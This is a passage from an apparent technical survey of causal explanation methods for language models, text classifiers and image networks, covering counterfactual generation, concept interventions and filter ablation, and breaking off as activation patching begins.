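A researcher can use the direct effect to check whether the model was still using "small" when it chose "seeds". The person who asked for advice is more likely to care about the total effect, since without "small" the answer would probably have been about dogs. A word can therefore be relevant even when its direct effect is near zero. In Halpern and Pearl's terms, holding "hamster" fixed is one contingency, and "small" can be a cause because the outcome depends on it under a different contingency.

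### Turning a text into a number

To measure an effect on a whole answer, we need a rule for measuring how much two answers differ, just as we need a rule for matching an object detector's boxes. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, which introduces a tool called MExGen, compares several such rules. It calls them scalarizers because each turns a text into a single number.

If the model reveals its probabilities, one can measure how likely the original answer remains after a change to the prompt. MExGen averages the log probability of each original token:

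(1/ℓ) × Σ log p(token t | altered prompt, original tokens before t),

where ℓ is the number of tokens in the answer. Each term holds the earlier tokens fixed, so a single term measures a direct effect. Yet the sum of the terms is the log of the probability that the model, left free, would write exactly this answer. In the pet example, that probability falls from 0.56 to 0.079 (counting only the two uncertain words), and nearly all of the fall comes from "hamster".

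This score counts a harmless rewording as a loss. It also measures only how unlikely the old answer has become, not what the model would write instead. In long answers, averaging can also hide a change to one important word. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.90, and a change to the prompt lowers the probability of one decisive "not" to 0.01. The average log probability falls by 0.045. It falls by the same amount if the probability of every token drops from 0.90 to 0.86, which may change nothing important.

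When only the text is available, one can have the model write a new answer and measure how close it is in meaning to the original. MExGen can compare embeddings of the two answers, or use a second model to compute how probable the original answer is given the new one. Rewording has little effect on such scores, but they can also be high for two sentences that share a topic and contradict each other on a fact.

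A judge's verdict is the closest equivalent to the kept-or-lost outcome for an image classifier. The judge could be a person or another language model. MExGen uses a model trained to decide whether one text implies another. The verdict depends on the direction of the test. "The museum opens at nine on Sundays" implies "The museum opens at nine", but not the reverse, so MExGen can run the test both ways. A verdict covers only what the judge was asked about, and any mistake the judge makes will appear in the explanation as an effect of the prompt.

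The table shows how the scores would probably treat two changes to the answer "The museum opens at nine".

| Score | Model now prefers "It opens at 9 a.m." | Model now prefers "The museum opens at ten" | What the score loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original answer | low | low | Whether the new answer means the same |
| Similarity of meaning | high | fairly high | Small differences that matter |
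| Judge's verdict | kept | lost | Tone, detail and degree |

In MExGen's tests on summarization and question answering, some text-only scores produced explanations much like those based on log probabilities, depending on the model and the task. This is useful to people who can see a model's replies but not its probabilities. However, participants in a user study judged some methods more faithful than others that the automatic tests had rated as similar.

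### Which input words go with which output words?

A single number for the whole answer cannot show that one part of the input produced the beginning and another part the end. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, had already addressed this for systems that turn one sequence into another, such as translation programs. Their method, SOCRAT, takes these steps:

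1. A separate network writes variations of the input sentence. For "Students said they looked forward to his class", these include "Students said they looked around to his class" and "Producers said they looked forward to his cities".
2. The system under study translates each variation.
3. For every word in the original translation, a logistic regression estimates how much the presence of each original input word raises the chance that this output word appears.
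4. An algorithm divides the words into groups, each with some input words and some output words, so that the links it has to cut between groups are as weak as possible. It takes into account how uncertain each link is.

The outcome here is whether a particular word still appears in the output. The system writes each translation from scratch, so the links include indirect effects, but a word replaced by a synonym counts as lost.

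In one test of SOCRAT, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola planted a bias in the training data so that they would know the correct explanation. They took about 6,000 translation pairs in which the French used the informal "tu", added "However" to the start of the English, and mixed them with a million ordinary pairs. A network trained on this collection translated "However, you might think this is good" with "tu", and SOCRAT found a strong link between "however" and the informal words. The researchers confirmed the link by removing "however" from the sentence, which switched the translation to the formal register.

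They also examined Microsoft's commercial translator. It used masculine French forms for a talented doctor and feminine ones for a charming dancer, although the English sentences didn't specify either person's gender. SOCRAT linked "doctor" to a masculine "ce" and "charming" to "danseuse", the feminine word for dancer. A poorly trained dialogue system gave the sensible reply "I don't know" to "What do you mean it doesn't matter?", but almost the only words that influenced it were "What" and "you".

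Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that regression finds correlations, which may differ greatly from causes. This is partly a problem here because the network that writes the variations can change several words together. If "forward" usually disappears when "looked" does, regression cannot reliably separate their effects. It also ignores the new words, so it would attribute to the loss of "class" an effect that came from the arrival of "cities". But if the experimenter removes words independently at random, the regression weights still estimate average causal effects, much as D-RISE does for pixels with random masks.

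### From long documents to single statements

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses random removal of this kind to find which sentences of a supplied document a language model used in its answer. It distinguishes the sources that led the model to make a statement from those that support the statement. If the model makes a false statement because it misread a sentence, that sentence caused the statement but does not support it, so a method that looks for supporting evidence may find nothing.

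ContextCite keeps or deletes each sentence of a document at random and records the probability p of the model's original answer. It repeats this for a number of random selections, converts each p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fits a linear formula that adds up the weights of the sentences kept. The fitting procedure favours formulas in which most weights are zero. Few sentences usually matter, so a small number of runs can be enough. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a 98-sentence document, and two sentences accounted for most of the effect.

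A linear formula works well when the effects of sentences add up, as they nearly did in that example, but less well when two sentences state the same fact. Suppose the log-odds of the answer are 4 as long as either sentence remains and −4 when both are gone. The best linear fit, without the preference for zeros, gives each sentence a weight of 4. This seems to predict that deleting only one of them would lower the log-odds by 4, but it would change nothing. Scoring each sentence by deleting it alone would be worse, because both would score zero. The weights are best understood as average effects over many random deletions.

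ContextCite can also explain one statement within a longer answer. It measures a direct effect, because it computes the probability of that statement given the document, the question and the original answer up to that point. Suppose a medical record says that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and the model writes "The patient is allergic to penicillin. Amoxicillin is therefore unsafe." The sentence in the record should get a high score for the first statement but may get a score near zero for the second, since the model's answer already mentions the allergy. Someone checking the warning about amoxicillin would have to trace it back to the record through the first statement.

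Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to shorten documents to their most relevant parts, and the model then answered questions better on several benchmarks. They also used the scores to find text that an attacker had planted in a document to control the answer.

MExGen reduces the computation needed for long inputs differently. It scores whole sentences first and divides only the most important ones into phrases or words. One version changes only a few neighbouring units at a time. Another fits a linear formula to about ten altered inputs per unit, whereas LIME would use thousands regardless of length. In one news summary, MExGen traced the word "motorway" to "M54", a British road, so the method can find connections between different words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the same strategy to three newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It scores the sentences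 of a passage by the probability of the model's answer, then looks for important words in the top-ranked sentence only. If the answer depended on two words in different sentences, this search would pick out at most one of those words.

### Keeping the same luck

Random sampling does not affect ContextCite or MExGen's probability score because they keep the original answer and only recompute its probability. Comparing newly generated answers is harder because sampling alone can change them. Running each prompt many times shows how often each answer occurs, but not what the model would have answered on a particular occasion if the prompt had been different.

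Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, try to answer that question by exactly repeating the random part of the original run, using a sampling rule called the Gumbel-max trick. For every token in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and adds it to the log of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest total. This method selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it.

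The random numbers, or noise, are exogenous variables in a structural causal model. Together, the prompt and the noise determine the answer. To find the counterfactual answer, one changes the prompt, or a word the model has already written, and runs the model again with the same noise at each position. To reproduce the noise, Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator during the first run, which takes little memory.

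*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) develops a similar method for when the sampling noise behind a text was not saved. The method draws new noise at random from all the values that would have produced the observed tokens. Different noise values can produce the same text, so the method yields a range of counterfactual texts.

Suppose a model gave token A a probability of 0.4 and token B 0.6, and the sampler drew A. The prompt is then changed so that the two are equally likely. The logs of 0.4 and 0.6 are −0.916 and −0.511, so A can have won only if its noise exceeded B's by more than 0.405. With equal probabilities, A wins if its noise exceeds B's by any amount, and it already does. The method therefore always keeps A, whereas a fresh run of the model on the changed prompt would choose A half the time.

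If the sampler had drawn B instead, the same noise would lead to A in one case out of six:

| Token drawn originally | Chance of A with the same noise | Chance of A in a fresh run |
|---|---|---|
| A (probability 0.4) | 1 | 1/2 |
| B (probability 0.6) | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Either | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two methods give A the same probability under the new prompt and differ only in what they predict would have happened in a run where we already know the original token.

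The Gumbel-max rule has counterfactual stability, which means another token can replace the original one only if its probability was multiplied by a larger factor than the original token's. In the example, A's probability was multiplied by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and B's by 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, so B cannot replace A.

Other rules fit the model's probabilities equally well. For example, a sampler could draw a number u between 0 and 1 and output A under the original prompt if u is below 0.4. Under the new prompt, with the same u, it could output A if u is below 0.5, so an original A would always stay. It could instead output A if u is at least 0.5, so B would always replace an original A. Both samplers output A half the time under the new prompt, so no number of ordinary runs could distinguish them. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other choices are possible. They defend theirs as simple and as part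 of a tradition, dating back to Thurstone in 1927, of describing decisions as fixed preferences plus noise.

### The case for running the model again

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that a fresh run already gives a proper counterfactual answer. Computers produce random numbers with a deterministic program that may start from something like the time of day. Taken literally, this means that what the model would have answered to another prompt could depend on the day of the week. Beckers thinks nobody means this when asking about a language model, and proposes treating each token as truly random.

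On this view, changing the prompt changes the causes of every token in the answer, because each token depends on all the text before it. Beckers proves that the original outcome then carries no information about the new one, so anyone who can send a prompt to a model can generate counterfactuals by running it on a changed prompt. The Gumbel methods, by contrast, require control of the sampler or access to the model's probabilities, which companies often do not provide.

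Beckers also objects that Gumbel noise adds preferences beyond stability. In one example, three outputs have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the second occurs. A changed input then makes the second impossible and gives the first and third probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The original output can no longer be preserved, yet the Gumbel rule gives the other two 0.35 and 0.65, a shift that nothing in the observed run seems to justify.

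For explanation, the most important objection is to the preference for similar outputs itself. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the prompt that would have led to a clearly different answer. A method that favours the original answer makes such changes look rarer than they are, so good explanations are harder to find. If the sampler had drawn B in the example, the changed prompt would lead to A half the time in fresh runs but only a sixth of the time with the same noise. Beckers instead suggests comparing only answers that differ substantially from the original and are at least as probable, but has not yet tested this.

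A fresh run has the opposite weakness, because it can make chance look like an effect. After drawing B, the model would produce A in 40% of fresh runs even with the same prompt. Only the rise from 40% to 50% is due to changing the prompt. Beckers gives an extreme case in which 1,000 outputs are equally likely before and after a change to the input. A fresh run would almost certainly give a different output, while stability keeps the output the same. Most people would prefer stability here. If adding a space to a prompt left every probability unchanged, it would be odd to say that the answer would have been different without the space.

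The change in how often each answer occurs is the safest evidence of how a prompt affects a model's answers in general, because it does not depend on the sampler. A claim about one particular answer needs an assumption about the noise, which the explanation should state.

### What the same noise makes visible

Using the same noise helps even when only averages matter. In the A and B example, the two prompts give different tokens in 10% of pairs of runs with the same noise, and in 50% of pairs with independent noise. Less of the difference is due to chance when the noise is the same, so estimating the prompt's average effect equally well takes about a fifth as many pairs.

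Reusing the same noise also makes individual texts easier to compare. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure, but it vanishes and she ends up alone. They changed her name to "Maeve" in the first sentence and had the model rewrite the rest. With new noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the same noise, it stayed identical for more than a sentence, but Maeve then wished for her lost love and got him back. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words of the story. In this run, changing the name turned a sad ending into a happy one, but it might not do so with other noise.

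They repeated the comparison with answers to 2,000 questions, replacing one word in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half. For both models, the continuations were closer to the original with the same noise than with new noise. This also held for a sampler without counterfactual stability, but the similarity was weaker.

The method has a practical limit because the noise is tied to positions in the text. If the new version contains "she'd" where the original had "she had", later words can shift position and be affected by noise that originally helped select other words. The new version may then lose much of its similarity to the original for reasons unrelated to the altered word.

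In another experiment, Chatzi and colleagues measured the direct and total effects of sex on income. They had Llama 3 write census records for fictional people, then changed the sex in each record and recomputed the income with the same noise. For the direct effect, they held everything written between sex and income fixed, including the occupation. For the total effect, they let the model rewrite that text. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their sex was changed to female, and most women's stayed the same or rose when theirs was changed to male. The total effect varied more than the direct effect. The median incomes of men and women in the original records were equal, so comparing them would not have revealed the bias.

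The order of the fields affects these results because a word in generated text can only influence what comes after it, even where the real-world causes run the other way. The model wrote each person's education after the income, so sex could not affect income through education. If the prompt had asked for education first, sex could have affected income that way, and the total effect might have been different.

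Ravfogel and colleagues use the same noise to look for side effects of editing a model. They edited GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then compared its continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences before and after the edit. Two ordinary samples would have differed even without an edit. With the same noise, the continuations would have changed only if the edit had side effects, and they differed by 10 to 15%. Small differences in early tokens accumulated as the text went on.

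*Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise for a different purpose, to produce altered versions of student writing. Adjusting the noise controls how closely the new text follows a reference text. Because a student's essay did not come from a language model's sampler, the noise does not record how the student wrote it and cannot show what the student would have written.

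## Can one intervene on meaning instead of words?

Suppose a restaurant chain uses a classifier to predict star ratings from reviews, and a manager wants to know how much complaints about service lower the predicted rating. One customer writes, "We waited forty minutes for a menu, and I ended up fetching our water myself." No single word expresses the complaint, so deleting any one word leaves it intact. Deleting the whole sentence removes the complaint, but also any clues in it to the writer's mood.

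The manager is asking about a concept, a property of a text that people can recognise even when it is spread over many words. Tone, topic and the gender of the person described are other examples. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) observe that readers could probably still tell which politician an article discusses if the politician's name were deleted. Concepts also tend to occur together. A commentator's adjectives depend on which politician the article is about, so a classifier that labels articles about one politician negative may be responding to the politician or to the adjectives.

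### The causal concept effect

For image classifiers, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the effect of a concept as

E[f(x) | do(concept present)] − E[f(x) | do(concept absent)],

where f(x) is the classifier's score for a label and E is the average over images. The experimenter changes only the concept. Comparing existing images with and without it would also pick up the effects of whatever tends to accompany it, as cars often accompany bicycles.

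Goyal and colleagues drew images of a single bar, with its orientation as the label and its colour as the concept. When 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, a network with enough training data learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar didn't change the answer, so colour's causal effect was zero. TCAV, a method that measures how the output responds to a direction inside the network associated with a concept, still gave colour the highest possible importance, 1.0. When the shares were 99% and 1%, the network used colour, and the causal effect was 0.58, whereas comparing the average scores of red and green bars gave 1.00.

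Replacing a male doctor in a photograph with a female doctor in the same pose and clothes is much harder. Goyal and colleagues trained a second network, a generator, to produce pairs of images from the same random numbers but with different values of the concept. For the strongly biased bars, this gave an accurate estimate of 0.59, while a version that started from real images gave only 0.30. The generator learns from the same biased pictures as the classifier, so it may add a car whenever it produces a bicycle.

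They suggest two checks. Changing the label itself should have a large effect, and changing a dummy concept unrelated to the label should have almost none. An estimate that fails either check is probably wrong, but passing both doesn't prove it right.

### Three ways to change a concept in a text

The same definition applies to texts. A concept's effect for one text is the change in the classifier's output when the concept changes. Researchers change the concept in three main ways.

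The first method, which is slow and expensive, is to have people rewrite the text. An editor receives a review and an instruction such as "make the opinion of the food negative and leave everything else alone". The difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and edited versions is the estimated effect for that review. Averaging these differences over many reviews gives an estimate of the general effect.

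A language model can do the rewriting instead. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which. The prompt specifies the concept to change and the confounders to hold fixed. A confounder influences both the concept and other parts of the text, as the choice of politician influences both the adjectives and the topics of an article. The prompt leaves the mediators free to change, because the altered concept affects the text through them. To measure only the direct effect, one would hold the mediators fixed too.

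The third way leaves the text alone and removes the concept from the numbers with which the network represents it. CausaLM, the method of Feder and colleagues, does this for classifiers built on BERT:

1. It continues BERT's original language training.
2. It adds a small classifier that tries to detect the concept from BERT's internal values. BERT learns to make this classifier fail, while the classifier keeps trying to succeed.
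3. It adds another classifier for a control concept, such as race when the concept under study is gender. BERT learns to help this one, so that it doesn't discard the control concept as well.
4. It trains a new mood or sentiment classifier on the altered BERT and compares its answers with those of the original classifier.

During steps 1 to 3, BERT's training minimises

L(language) + L(control concept) − λ × L(concept),

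where each L is the error on one task and λ sets how strongly the network should forget. The minus sign rewards BERT for the detector's mistakes.

Feder and colleagues tested CausaLM on sentences built from templates, which let them write exact counterparts. For example, "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" becomes "Dan feels excited as he walks to the gym". They trained a classifier to identify the mood, once on data where gender and race were almost unrelated to mood and once on data where they were correlated with it. The table gives the average total change in the classifier's probabilities. INLP is an alternative method that repeatedly finds and deletes directions in the network's internal values that reveal the concept.

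| Concept and training data | Exact counterparts | CausaLM | INLP | Difference between group averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.02 |
| Gender, biased | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 | 0.057 |
| Race, balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.08 |
| Race, biased | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 | 0.19 |

CausaLM comes closest in every row. Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP overestimates the effects because it doesn't protect control concepts.

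The group averages in the last column are at a disadvantage, however, because opposite effects can cancel. The first column avoids this by taking the absolute change for each pair before averaging, while the last column averages first. This probably explains much of the gap for adjectives in product and film reviews, where the exact effect was 0.397 and the difference between group averages was 0.01. Removing adjectives may make a glowing review less positive and a scathing one less negative, and these changes would largely cancel.

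Using absolute changes also makes it hard for CausaLM to produce a very small estimate, because it compares two separately trained classifiers, which will disagree slightly even about texts where the concept is irrelevant. That may be why its estimate for race with balanced data is three times the true value. CausaLM can also only estimate the effect of removing information about a concept from the network, so it can't distinguish changing a complaint into praise from leaving the complaint out.

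### A review in which the tone changes with the food

Each of these methods assumes that one can change a concept while leaving the others alone. An example with invented numbers shows what happens when an editor changes two. The classifier predicts a star rating for a restaurant review and for three altered versions:

| Version | Predicted stars |
|---|---|
| "The lobster was wonderful, the waiter was rude, and we had a lovely evening." | 4.0 |
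| Food changed: "The lobster was terrible, the waiter was rude, and we had a lovely evening." | 2.8 |
| Tone changed: "The lobster was wonderful, the waiter was rude, and we had a miserable evening." | 3.3 |
| Both changed: "The lobster was terrible, the waiter was rude, and we had a miserable evening." | 1.9 |

An editor asked to make the food opinion negative may well produce the last version, because few people would call an evening lovely after a terrible meal and a rude waiter. The estimated effect of the food opinion is then −2.1 stars, although changing only the food lowers the rating by 1.2. Subtracting the effect of tone doesn't correct the estimate, because changing only the tone of the original lowers the rating by 0.7, which would leave 1.4 for the food instead of 1.2.

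Whether −2.1 is a mistake depends on how the review came about. If a bad lobster would have spoiled the evening, tone is a mediator, and −2.1 is the correct total effect. But the writer may be cheerful and tend to praise both the food and the evening. In that case cheerfulness is a confounder, the closing remark should stay as it is, and the correct effect is −1.2. We can't tell which is true from the review alone, so estimating the effect of a concept, unlike the effect of masking a pixel, requires assumptions about how people write.

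### Restaurant reviews edited by people

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced a large set of human edits for testing explanation methods. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 OpenTable reviews, making the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise positive, negative or absent. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" became "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The collection contains 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it a star rating.

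In 99% of the edits, a majority of annotators agreed that the aspect had the intended new value. But nobody labelled overall tone as a separate concept, so a change like the one from "lovely" to "miserable" could pass this check.

One can use the star ratings to compare how an edit affects human readers with how it affects a classifier, in this case BERT trained to predict the ratings. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

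| Aspect | Human readers | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues regard BERT and human readers as well aligned. Both rank the aspects in the same order, but BERT responds about 45% more strongly than readers to a change in service.

The researchers scored each explanation method by comparing the change it predicted in BERT's probabilities for the five possible star ratings with the change the human edit caused. They measured the error in direction, in size and in both together.

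To estimate what BERT would output if the lobster were terrible, their baseline found another review with bad food, good decor and rude service and used BERT's output for that review. This very simple baseline performed best overall. Of the other methods, only INLP and a simple regression on the aspects achieved the best score on any of the three measures.

The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the baseline was given the aspect's new value and several other methods, including CausaLM, were not. INLP also did better than CausaLM here. This contradicts the results of Feder and colleagues less than it seems to, because INLP tied for first place only on the measure of direction. That measure ignores size, so a method can do well on it while greatly overestimating effects.

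### Rewriting and matching

The baseline is a form of matching, which uses the most similar real text with the desired value instead of an imagined one. For the review with the rude waiter, a match with good service might be "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." This review has the right aspects, but a different person wrote it about a different meal.

Gat and colleagues improved on this by training a network to judge similarity. The network learns to place a review close to versions in which a language model changed only the desired aspect, and far from versions in which the language model changed a different aspect. The method uses the language model only during training, and matching is up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting every text.

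They compared matching with rewriting on the CEBaB reviews, using five classifiers that ranged from small BERT-type networks to Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. The table gives the average error (lower is better) when each method uses one substitute text and when it averages over ten.

| Source of the substitute text | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5, a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
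| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Matching with the trained network | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on the four aspects | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the desired value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting clearly performs best. Averaging helps every method, and averaging over ten random reviews works slightly better than using one review carefully matched on its aspects. A single real review evidently adds a lot of irrelevant variation. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the candidates, the trained network's error fell to 0.09, so the lack of good matches had been a bigger problem than the difficulty of finding them.

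They also prove that methods based on approximate counterfactual texts correctly rank the effects of two concepts whenever the approximate texts have the same average effect on the classifier as a true intervention. A rewrite that changes the tone along with the food does not meet this condition.

The low error of the rewriting methods may partly reflect how the test works. If the crowdworker and ChatGPT both turn a lovely evening into a miserable one, their texts will agree, and the shared mistake will not show up in the measured error. T5 also had the advantage of training on human edits like those in the test. Gat and colleagues found similar results on a second collection, about people's stance on topics such as abortion. GPT-4 wrote the reference texts for that collection, so a rewriting model could again score well by making the same choices as the reference.

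### Rewriting the rewrite

Language models also make changes that nobody requested, such as correcting spelling or smoothing out clumsy sentences. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting each text twice, first to change the concept and then to change it back. It compares the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so both texts in the comparison have been through the language model. The paper applies this method to three publicly available reward models, networks that score a language model's answers.

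Suppose the lobster review contains spelling mistakes, and correcting them raises the predicted rating by 0.3. If a language model changes only the food opinion and the spelling, the new review is rated 2.8 + 0.3 = 3.1. Compared with the original's 4.0, the effect of the food opinion appears to be −0.9. Changing the food opinion back gives a correctly spelled positive review rated 4.0 + 0.3 = 4.3. The difference between the two rewrites is 3.1 − 4.3 = −1.2, which is the correct effect.

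Double rewriting does not remove the effect of tone. If the first rewrite makes the evening miserable and the second makes it lovely again, the ratings are 2.2 and 4.3, and the estimate is −2.1. The method cancels changes that both rewrites share, but here the second rewrite reverses the change in tone along with the change in food.

### Texts with a known causal structure

A researcher who decides in advance how the concepts influence one another does not have to guess what else an edit should change. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, built three collections of texts this way: interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts workplace violence; descriptions of symptoms, from which it predicts a disease; and job applicants' personal statements, from which it predicts their quality. Together they contain about 3,200 pairs of texts, each made as follows:

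1. Equations and random noise determine the value of every concept.
2. The program draws a persona, which is a few facts about the writer, and a template, which outlines the text.
3. GPT-4o writes the text from the concepts, persona and template, always choosing the most probable token.
4. To make the counterfactual, the program changes one concept, recomputes all the concepts that depend on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again. The noise, persona and template stay the same.

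In the nurse interviews, for instance, a number from 0 to 3 stands for the department. It is the rounded value of

0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise,

where gender is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and race is 0 for an African American nurse. With noise of 0.8, an African American man gets 1.7, which rounds to 2, the psychiatric department. If he were a woman, the sum would be 1.2, which rounds to 1, intensive care. Changing the gender therefore changes the department as well, and the reference effect of gender includes any effect of this move.

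Matching did better than rewriting on these texts. The table gives each method's average error and how often it put two effects in the right order.

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, using a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Deleting the concept from internal values (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

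Rewriting put the effects in the correct order about as often as chance would. The last row covers only the disease texts and the models whose internal values the researchers could change.

Toker and colleagues conclude that rewriting did well earlier because it imitated human editors. Gemini chooses what to change in a text, while the reference follows the equations. This is plausible, but their results suggest it is not the whole explanation. Matching on predicted concepts does not follow the equations either, because it looks for a text in which all the other concepts stay the same, yet it still beats rewriting.

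A comparison of four prompts for Gemini supports this. On the personal statements, telling Gemini to hold every other concept fixed gave an error of 0.54. Letting the mediators change gave 0.57, although Toker and colleagues describe this prompt as the best and use it everywhere else. The difference is too small to affect the ranking of methods, but the prompt that ignored the equations did no worse than the one that let Gemini follow them. Matching may do well mainly because GPT-4o wrote both the candidates and the reference texts, so they share its style. The best matching method also relies on a DeBERTa network trained on the same task. Its error was 0.16 when the model under study was another DeBERTa network, but 0.48 when it was GPT-4o.

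A known causal structure determines which concepts should change, but GPT-4o still generates the wording. In one published pair of texts, the male nurse is called James, while the female nurse has no name. If a classifier responds to the name, that response counts as part of the effect of gender. Toker and colleagues treat GPT-4o as part of the causal model, so every difference between the two texts is, by definition, a consequence of the intervention. Human readers gave the pairs an average score of 4.44 out of 5 for how convincingly they read as two versions of the same person's text.

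The equations also give a concept's true effect on the outcome, so one can compare it with a model's response. For the personal statements, changing an applicant's race altered GPT-4o's probabilities by a total of 0.42 on average, compared with a true effect of 0.64. Toker and colleagues attribute this weak response to training intended to reduce bias. But in the nurse interviews, GPT-4o responded to race more strongly than any of the other four models did, at 0.72 compared with a true effect of 0.48. If such training explains the first result, it does not weaken the response to race in every task.

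### Editing a scene for a detector

For an object detector, the equivalent intervention adds, removes or alters one object in a scene. To measure how much dogs affect the detection of frisbees, one would take many photographs of frisbees, make one version of each with a dog and one without, and average the difference in confidence for the frisbee's box. One would still need a matching rule to identify that box in both versions. To study an attribute, one could recolour the frisbee instead. Dreyer and colleagues made such an edit by removing the dog from a frisbee photograph, and Aghakishiyeva and colleagues did so by moving seals into offices and cities.

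Goyal and colleagues ran a more controlled version with a classifier. They cut an object out of one photograph and pasted it into pictures of bathrooms and showers, at the same size and in the same place each time. When 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers in the training data contained the object, its effect on the "bathroom" score was 0.69. Without this intervention, comparing pictures that did and did not contain the object gave 0.84. They chose rooms that are easy to confuse because the network ignored the object when the rooms were easy to tell apart.

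Pasting a dog into a detector's input image could also cover part of the frisbee, or add a sharp edge beside it that changes the box the detector draws around the frisbee. One remedy would be to paste a bush with the same outline in the same place in the version without a dog. Comparing the two pictures would then cancel much of the effect of pasting, just as comparing two rewrites cancels the effect of corrected spelling.

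## What do interventions inside the network add?

Editing an input can show that a network responds to a word, an object or a concept, but not which components produce the response. To find those components, researchers leave the input unchanged and overwrite values inside the network while it runs. This requires access to the network's internals, which companies often withhold. It also raises the masking problem again, because each removed value needs a replacement.

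### Switching off filters in an image classifier

Many image classifiers consist largely of layers of filters. Each filter responds to one small pattern and outputs a grid of numbers that shows where the pattern occurs and how strongly.

Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, ranked filters by how much accuracy would fall without them. The usual test removes a filter and retrains the network, which takes a lot of computation, so they instead built a structural causal model that imitates the network. They reduced each filter's output grid to one number, its overall strength, and fitted equations that predict this strength from the strengths in the layer before. While collecting data, they set a random 10% of a layer's filters to zero so that the equations would also be fitted to interventions. They then set one filter's strength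 to zero in the fitted model and measured the drop in accuracy.

The ranking describes the fitted model, so it is useful only if that model behaves like the network. On CIFAR-10, the fitted model of VGG19 classified 90.2% of images correctly, against 91% for VGG19 itself. For ResNet32 the figures were 72.7% and 92.4%, and for LeNet5 they were 83.0% and 70.6%. Narendra and colleagues consider these results satisfactory, but the LeNet5 model's higher accuracy shows that it doesn't reproduce all of the network's mistakes. Even equal accuracy wouldn't show that zeroing a filter has the same effect in the fitted model and the network. To check, one could zero the filter in the real network and run the images again, without retraining.

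Debbi (2021) introduced CexCNN in *Causal Explanation of Convolutional Neural Networks*. According to Carloni, the method first gives each filter a degree of responsibility, which weights its importance to the class. It then projects these weights back onto the image to compute each region's "blame", and returns the regions with the most blame as the explanation.

*CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024) tests whether a filter is a cause by removing it while keeping all other filters the same. If the probability of the class falls from P to P′, the filter is causal, and P − P′ measures its contribution. Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat" with probability 0.90. If removing one filter lowers the probability to 0.60, that filter contributes 0.30. If removing another raises it to 0.95, that filter was reducing the probability of "cat". This is the but-for test with a graded outcome. It considers no contingencies,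 so its score is neither contingency-based responsibility nor sufficient responsibility.

The projection works because a filter's grid preserves the rough layout of the image. If an important filter responds mainly around the cat's ear, the ear gets much of the blame. In Chockler and Halpern's theory, blame is the responsibility someone could expect to bear for an outcome, given what they knew. CexCNN instead uses the word for a region's share of the filters' importance. Debbi reports that the method can locate the features that contributed most to a decision, and that removing the less important filters can make a network smaller. However, projecting a weight onto a region doesn't test whether the label depends on that region. A filter near the last layer can draw on a large part of the image, so one would still have to mask the ear to check.

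*SUNY* (2023) draws one map for necessity and one for sufficiency. Its filter version sets to zero the weights of either the filters it is testing or all the other filters.

Some of this work overstates how it differs from masking pixels. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2024) describes input-perturbation methods as focusing on correlations between the perturbations and the output. But the experimenter chooses which pixels to mask, so masking is as much an intervention as zeroing a filter. Internal interventions add information about where in the network an effect arises.

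### Three runs of a language model

Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value the network computed for a different input. Mueller illustrates it with a model that should continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". The outcome is the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs before it converts them into probabilities. With invented numbers, the three runs might go as follows:

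1. In the original run, the model reads "The manager" and the score for "is" exceeds the score for "are" by 3.
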